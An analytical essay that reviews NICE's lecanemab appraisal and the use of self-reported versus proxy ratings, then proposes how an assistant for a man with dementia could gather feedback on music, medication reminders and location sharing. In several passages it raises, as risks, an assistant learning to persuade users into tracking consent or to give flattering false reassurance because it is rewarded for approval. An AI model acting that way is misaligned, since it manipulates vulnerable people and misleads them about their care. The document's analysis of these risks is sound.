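*Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* presents NICE's rejection of lecanemab, a drug that modestly slows early Alzheimer's disease, as a case of proxy ratings keeping a treatment from patients. According to the commentary, NICE was concerned that proxy data might have understated the drug's value. NICE's documents do not support that account.

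NICE's first draft, *Lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2024), lists the concern among points raised by stakeholders, but the committee reached no conclusion about it. The committee had doubts about both self-reports and proxy ratings. The manufacturer, Eisai, first used self-reports for mild cognitive impairment and mild dementia, and proxy ratings for moderate and severe dementia. Independent reviewers objected that the self-reports were implausibly high, above those of the general population of the same age and sex. Eisai then switched to proxy ratings for every stage, explaining that the self-reports were inconsistent.

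In the final draft, NICE's *Lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2025), the committee went back to using self-reports instead of proxy ratings for the two milder stages, at which patients would receive the drug. It noted that nobody knows how severe Alzheimer's has to be before people can't rate their own quality of life accurately.

It is also unclear whether proxy ratings would understate the benefit. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply time by a quality-of-life score where 1 is full health. In the MODEM study, average EQ-5D scores depended on the rater. Self-ratings averaged 0.8 in both mild and moderate dementia, while proxy ratings averaged 0.7 in mild dementia and 0.5 in moderate dementia.

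| Source of the ratings | QALYs from staying in mild dementia a year longer before it becomes moderate | QALYs from living an extra year with mild dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports for both stages | 0 | 0.8 |
| Proxies for both stages | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Self-reports for mild, proxies for moderate | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Proxy ratings lower the estimated value of extra life but raise the estimated value of delaying decline, because proxies see a larger drop between the stages. With self-reports alone, the delay would appear worthless. The mixture NICE chose favours the drug at least as much as either alternative, partly because some of the apparent drop between mild and moderate dementia comes from changing the rater. These figures come from a different study, and Eisai's model also included effects on carers and movement between other stages. In the appraisal itself, NICE found that the choice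 between self-reports and proxy ratings had "a very small effect" on the results.

The other costs and benefits mattered far more. Under the committee's preferred assumptions, each QALY gained cost £93,769, compared with an acceptable level of around £20,000. With costs unchanged, the drug would have needed nearly five times the benefit to reach that level. The committee refused mainly because the benefit was small and the fortnightly hospital infusions and close monitoring were expensive.

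Eisai appealed, and a panel heard the case in January 2026. NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* records that the panel upheld Eisai's complaints that it had too little time to respond to evidence about infusion costs and that the committee had been unreasonable to rely on the EQ-5D for carers' own quality of life. Eisai had pointed out that 38% of carers in the study NICE used reported perfect health at every stage of the patient's illness, which it considered implausible. Neither successful complaint was about proxies' ratings of patients. Marshall (2026), in *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*, reported in July that the committee had met again and that Eisai was discussing possible NHS use with NICE.

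## Collecting feedback for an assistant used by someone with dementia

NICE could choose one source of ratings for each stage of dementia. For an assistant that talks to the same man every day, the source should also depend on the question, because he may be the best judge of whether he likes a song but a poor judge of whether he took his tablets. Several research systems for dementia care avoid this problem by learning from simulated patients, whose feelings and abilities the researchers define.

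### Whose feedback shapes existing systems

*Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot trained to help someone with dementia shop for groceries. GPT-4o played the shopper, who could be forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged at each step. The robot could say nothing, encourage the shopper, give a hint or give an instruction. The researchers chose the rewards themselves. The robot earned 50 points for each completed step, and lost 5 for each moment of anger and 1 for each moment of forgetfulness, confusion or disengagement. It also lost up to 5 points for more directive help, a penalty meant to protect the shopper's independence.

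The trained robot scored about 140, twice the score of one that acted at random. It learned to encourage angry shoppers, but the researchers had written a simulation in which encouragement ended anger 95% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence of what calms real people. Yuan and colleagues judged the conversations themselves and acknowledge that higher scores may not mean better care.

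*Human-Centered AI for Dementia Care* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a home that reminds people to eat. At each meal, the system picks three signals, such as music, a light and a video, and moves to a stronger one if ten minutes pass without a meal. It earns a reward of 1 if the person reacts or the sensors detect eating, and 0 otherwise. The best algorithm learned most simulated users' preferences within about 50 meals, or 17 days. With real users, this reward could be misleading. Users can press a button to report that they have eaten, and a man with memory loss might press it because he wrongly believes he has had lunch. Getting up to switch off an annoying video might also count as a reaction.

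In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model for calming a simulated patient during tasks such as taking medication. After each reply, fixed rules rated the patient's distress from 0 to 3, using signs such as crying, groaning or covering the ears, and rated resistance to care in the same way. The reward was the fall in each rating. If distress goes from 2 to 3 and then to 1, the two replies get rewards of −1 and +2, the same total as going straight from 2 to 1. The model therefore gains nothing by upsetting patients and then comforting them, although this is only approximately true once the method converts rewards to ranks.

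An AI judge also scored each conversation as a whole, and a separate safety check overrode every other reward. The override reduced the share of test conversations with a serious violation, such as endorsing something unsafe, from 6.8% to 2.1%, and the quality of care stayed the same. Rewarding a model for calming people evidently isn't enough to keep them safe. Six carers and four experts preferred the trained model to the alternatives, but no patients took part.

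Simulated patients, if they are realistic enough, are useful for finding dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026), 14 dementia-care experts rated 112 simulated responses and found them moderately to highly plausible overall. However, the simulated patients sometimes lost track of the task or behaved in ways that didn't fit the care setting. Gangaraju and colleagues warn that a system can do well in simulation and still fail in real care.

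*An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes Speaking Memories, a robot that prompts people to reminisce. In an early field test with real users, the robot replied slowly and handled turn-taking awkwardly, and the researchers then worked to fix both problems. Relatives and carers supply the life stories that the robot draws on, so these proxies influence which memories come up. If a daughter leaves out her father's first marriage, the robot probably won't ask about it.

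*Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia* (Elton, 2026) reports on smart glasses that identify objects and guide people through daily activities. Serban and Vaidyanathan are testing automated conversations in British smart homes (*Integration of an Automated Conversational Service Incorporating Speech Analysis in Dementia Care*, 2026). They began recruiting in August 2026 and plan to add features based on feedback from participants and other stakeholders. The service is also meant to reduce staff workload, so staff and residents may want different features.

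Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021), in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, list four risks of personalising robots for people with dementia:

- A robot that misjudges a person's needs or abilities can give unsafe help.
- A robot may override the person's wishes to protect their health.
- A person may come to prefer the robot to other people, or carers may visit less.
- A company can use what the robot learns to sell things or extract private information.

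One carer told the researchers about a woman with diabetes and cancer who wanted more than ten ice lollies a day. They made her happy but upset her stomach and disrupted her blood sugar. Carers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse. If the robot learned only from her pleasure, it would keep giving her lollies, but learning only from her carers' approval might lead it to refuse every time.

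### What people with dementia say they want

Treder, Lee and Tsvetanov (2024), in *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, surveyed 15 people with dementia and 14 supporters, who could be relatives or professional carers. Both groups thought language models would be most useful for navigation, reading and writing, and rated companionship lower. In an app, both cared most about privacy, clear information about what data it collects, and being able to delete their data.

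The two groups' averages were similar, but supporters overwhelmingly wanted empathy, voice control, ease of use and human involvement, while people with dementia tended to rate each of these either high or low. One person with dementia wanted accurate information, "not a cozy chat". A developer who asked only the supporters would have missed this split. The sample was small, and people who answer an online survey may be more comfortable with technology than most people with dementia.

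*Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place* (Berridge, 2024) reports the choices of 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Twenty-seven wanted to know if a technology was monitoring them, 26 wanted to stop using one that made them uncomfortable, and 25 wanted to be able to pause it. Twenty-one wanted someone to ask them again later in case their feelings had changed, and five did not.

Relatives tend to favour monitoring more than older adults do. In an earlier study that Berridge summarises, older adults and their adult children gave their views on location tracking, motion sensors and cameras. Whenever a parent and child disagreed, the child favoured the technology. All the children also underestimated how well their parents could understand the devices' basic functions.

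### Three decisions for one man

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains an assistant on paired labels from people with dementia and their proxies. The nearest work uses other kinds of feedback. *Empathy by Design* (2025) uses preference pairs to train a model for supportive conversations with patients and carers. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 participants edited their stated preferences and commented on an agent's choices to train it to make medical decisions for them. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes sorting clinicians' overrides of a medical AI by type and giving one type no weight in training.

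The procedure below is therefore an untested proposal. It similarly sorts answers by what they are evidence of. An answer can become a reward, which raises or lowers the score of similar behaviour; a factual correction, which changes the information the assistant relies on; or a condition of consent, which permits or forbids an action regardless of its score.

| | Which music to play | Whether to remind him about medication | Whether to share his location |
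|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the father | "Do you like this one?" | "Shall I remind you about your tablets at nine?" | "Can your daughter see on her phone where you are when you go out?" |
| Question for the daughter | "Which of these would he choose?" | "How many tablets were left on Sunday?" | "What would you do with this information?" |
| Other checks | Whether he hums along or leaves the room | A tablet count and a practical test | Whether he can explain what she would see |
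| Main use of the answer | Reward | Factual correction | Condition of consent |

The assistant should ask about a song while it is playing, so the father doesn't have to remember it. Kubota and colleagues note that carers often use short yes-or-no questions, which are easier for people with dementia. But some people say yes out of politeness, so the assistant could sometimes ask the opposite question, "Shall I turn this off?" If he says yes to both questions about the same song, neither answer should count.

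When the assistant knows nothing about a man with dementia, his daughter's answers are a sensible starting point, and his own reactions should gradually replace them. She should answer as she thinks he would, since her own dislike of brass bands is irrelevant to whether he enjoys them. If she lives with him and wants less noise, the assistant can keep the music's volume down without recording that he dislikes the song.

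Before reminding a man with dementia to take his tablets, the assistant needs to know whether he already has, because a badly timed reminder could lead him to take them twice. A pill organiser that records when he opens it would help, though it can't confirm that he swallowed the tablets. A weekly count of openings shows whether he needs reminders at all. His daughter can report the count, but her general opinion of how he copes shouldn't replace it.

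Suppose a man with dementia has five of his 14 weekly doses left at the end of the week. The assistant tells him he is managing perfectly, and he presses thumbs-up. The developer should mark that reply as inaccurate despite his approval. His preferences about the reminders are still useful. If he prefers a chime to a voice telling him he has forgotten something, the developer can use that preference as a reward.

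He may also refuse reminders altogether. The assistant should not wear him down by repeating them. A nurse or pharmacist should talk to him about the missed doses and, if they have reason to doubt that he can make this decision, assess whether he can. If he can, the assistant should respect his refusal.

**Location.** The wording of the request matters most here, because "Can we keep you safe when you go out?" is hard to refuse and doesn't mention tracking. The father should hear who would see his location, when they would see it and how to switch it off. He should also say in his own words what his daughter would see. Her opinion of whether he understands is a poor substitute, because adult children often underestimate their parents.

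It is usually best to ask the father without his daughter first. Dai and Moffatt (2021), in *Surfacing the Voices of People with Dementia*, reviewed their interviews with five pairs of people with dementia and carers, three other carers and four organisers of a social programme. Carers often rephrased questions and added to the answers, and the interviewer had to step in to make sure the person with dementia was heard. But having a carer present could also help. When one woman remembered being unable to speak during a social worker's visit, her carer reassured her that this interview was friendly. If the father wants his daughter in the room, she should be there, and her presence should be recorded.

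When an assistant asks a man with dementia whether his daughter may track his location, the developer should not use his answer as a training reward. An assistant rewarded whenever someone agreed to tracking could learn to ask persuasively, which would work best on the people who are easiest to persuade. His "yes" should also cover only what he agreed to. Permission for his daughter to see where he is outdoors doesn't let her listen through his phone, and it doesn't extend to her brother.

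The person with dementia and their carer may not actually disagree. Berridge quotes a carer who was happy to discover that her partner would be comfortable with a location tracker. In a pilot with 29 pairs, working through a planning tool together made carers better at predicting the other person's preferences about technology.

### What each label should record

A thumbs-up with no other information can't support this procedure. Each label needs at least four details:

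- **Who gave it.** The father, his daughter and a nurse may all use the same tablet computer, so the account name isn't enough.
- **Which perspective they were asked for.** The father reports his own experience or decision. His daughter may be giving his likely answer, her own view or something she saw.
- **The subject.** "Tuesday's 9 a.m. reminder was too loud" is useful. "Reminders: bad" could mean that he wants a quieter one or none.
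- **The date and time.** His taste may change over months, and his mood over a single afternoon.

The exact wording of the question is also worth keeping, along with a note of anyone who helped him answer.

Comments from *Co-STAR* (2026), a one-week study of a robot in people's homes, show why it matters whose preference a comment expresses. One participant, Esther, asked for a moderate volume because she was sensitive to loud noise. Another participant's daughter asked for a volume control, which could have been for her mother's comfort or her own. A man said of a woman that "she found the American accent odd", and added that a programme for English people ought to have an English voice. The accent may have bothered her, him or both, and a follow-up question to her would have settled which.

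With these details, the developer could compare the daughter's answers with her father's labels to estimate how well she predicts his taste, and weight her answers accordingly. Her answers should be recorded as her own. The DEMQOL crosswalk converts questionnaire totals, so the developer can't use it to infer his opinion of a song from hers.

### Noticing that his wishes or abilities have changed

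An assistant that gives old and new labels equal weight will be slow to detect a change. Suppose the father enjoyed a song on 18 of 20 evenings, then rejected it on the next ten. Under the counting rule that Chang and colleagues use, which starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the estimated chance that he will enjoy it tonight is 19/32, or 59%. Applying the rule to only those last ten evenings gives 1/12, or 8%.

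Chang and colleagues tested a sudden change of this kind, in which simulated users switched to a different signal after a month. The system took about 50 meals to adapt. A shorter memory would speed this up but also make the assistant overreact to a bad week. If the father enjoys the song nine evenings in ten, and each evening is independent of the others, he would reject it on three or more of five evenings less than 1% of the time. But an infection or a poor night's sleep could lead him to reject it on all five.

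Comparing a person's reactions to different things helps show whether their taste has changed or they are unwell. If they reject one song but still enjoy the others, their taste has probably changed. If they reject music, lunch and visitors in the same week, they may be ill or in pain, and someone should check on them before the assistant learns anything from those reactions. Many people with dementia become more confused and agitated later in the day, so evening reactions are best compared with those from other evenings.

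Paired labels can also show that something has changed. If the user and his daughter agreed about nine songs in ten in March but only five in ten in September, the cause could be a change in his taste, her mood or how often she visits. The drop is a reason to ask him more questions, but it shouldn't by itself lower the weight given to his answers.

Repeated checks are a more reliable guide to a person's abilities than anyone's impression. If leftover tablets rise from one a week to five, the person may need more help, or the pharmacy may have changed the packaging. Repeating the practical test with the new packet can help show which explanation is right.

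Consent also needs renewing. Kubota and colleagues recommend "ongoing consent", in which a robot asks for consent at several points and answers questions about what it is doing. But five of the 29 people in Berridge's sample didn't want to be asked again, so the father should help decide how often he is asked. A visible sign that tracking is on and an easy way to pause it would leave him in control between conversations.

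### Refusal and distress as feedback

A person who can no longer answer questions may still push a cup away, cover their ears or relax when a song begins. Observers should record what they saw before they interpret it. "He turned his head away from the spoon" is better evidence than "he refused his medicine", because he may have disliked the taste or had trouble swallowing.

How the assistant should respond to his behaviour depends on the decision involved. If he covers his ears, the assistant should stop the music and lower that song's score. If a reminder upsets him, the assistant should stop and try another approach later, but it shouldn't learn never to mention tablets. Someone needs to know if he keeps missing doses. If he becomes upset at the idea of being followed, or starts leaving his phone at home, location sharing should stop until somebody has talked to him. Kubota and colleagues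 say that people can withdraw consent through signs of distress as well as in words.

The reward that Song and colleagues used would be hard to apply in a real home. They compared several simulated conversations that began from the same situation, so any calming that would have happened anyway tended to cancel out. A real evening with the father can't be replayed to make that comparison. If the assistant plays music whenever he is restless and he usually settles within half an hour, music will look effective even if it does nothing. For mild restlessness, the assistant could sometimes wait ten minutes before playing music and compare the results, but it would be wrong to make him wait when he is in tears.

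Automatic detection of distress also needs caution. Kubota and colleagues cite evidence that one facial-analysis system is much less accurate for people with dementia than for other older adults. If a system misses distress, the person continues to suffer, and if it repeatedly raises false alarms, carers learn to ignore it. A daughter or nurse who knows that a man hums when he is anxious may recognise his distress more reliably than a camera-based system.

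Silence should be treated separately from other feedback. Chang and colleagues suggest that if a person stops responding to reminders, their dementia may have changed and a carer may need to step in. Recording each silence as a score of zero would only train the system to treat the reminders as ineffective. Silence also can't count as permission to share the person's location.

### Objections

The label record threatens his privacy because it would amount to a diary of his moods, mistakes and movements. Berridge lists higher insurance premiums and denial of coverage among the possible consequences of such data. Speaking Memories keeps raw recordings on local networks, which reduces the risk. Deletion is harder to guarantee, because if a developer has already trained a shared model on his labels, erasing them from a database doesn't remove their influence on the model. Permission to personalise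 his own assistant should therefore be separate from permission to train anyone else's.

Labelling a user as impaired also carries stigma, and other people may stop listening to him, even about the music he likes. It could be dangerous too, because the label would show an assistant trained on approval which users are likely to reward false reassurance. It is safer to record that he missed five doses last week than to add "lacks insight" to his profile, although anyone who reads enough such records could still guess the diagnosis.

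**Carers have interests of their own**, and some are reasonable. Kubota and colleagues imagine a person who enjoys baking, a carer who doesn't want them to use the oven, and a clinician who advises against desserts. The person is right that they enjoy baking, a practical test can show whether they can use the oven safely, and the clinician knows about diet. The carer may also be tired of cleaning the kitchen. That should be considered, but recorded as the carer's interest and not as evidence of what the person wants.

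Asking carers only for what they saw reduces this problem, but they can still choose what to mention. A nurse's occasional tablet count would provide a check. It is less clear who should check a decision about tracking when the person can't consent and the relative who wants the tracking would also speak for them. In Berridge's informal survey of American investigators who protect vulnerable adults, 31 of the 41 who answered the question didn't know what to recommend when someone lacked the capacity to consent to monitoring.

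The hardest practical objection is that one person provides too little data. Suppose the father prefers jazz to brass bands 70% of the time. It would take about 21 choices to rule out an even split with 95% confidence. If the assistant asks about music every night, that takes three weeks. For a similar preference about Saturday outings, it would take nearly five months, and his preferences may change in that time. Every question also uses up some of his patience, and trying things at random to see how he reacts could distress him.

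The assistant can keep a short, dated list of this man's preferences and update it with simple counts, so the developer doesn't need to train a separate reward model for him. The developer could pool labels from many consenting users to teach skills that most of them need, such as asking one clear question at a time, but pooled labels are much less suitable for deciding what he likes. In the *Co-STAR* study, Ray, who has a PhD, found the robot's activities too simple, while Esther liked the harder ones because she wanted to push herself. Averaging their ratings could have produced a difficulty level that suited neither.
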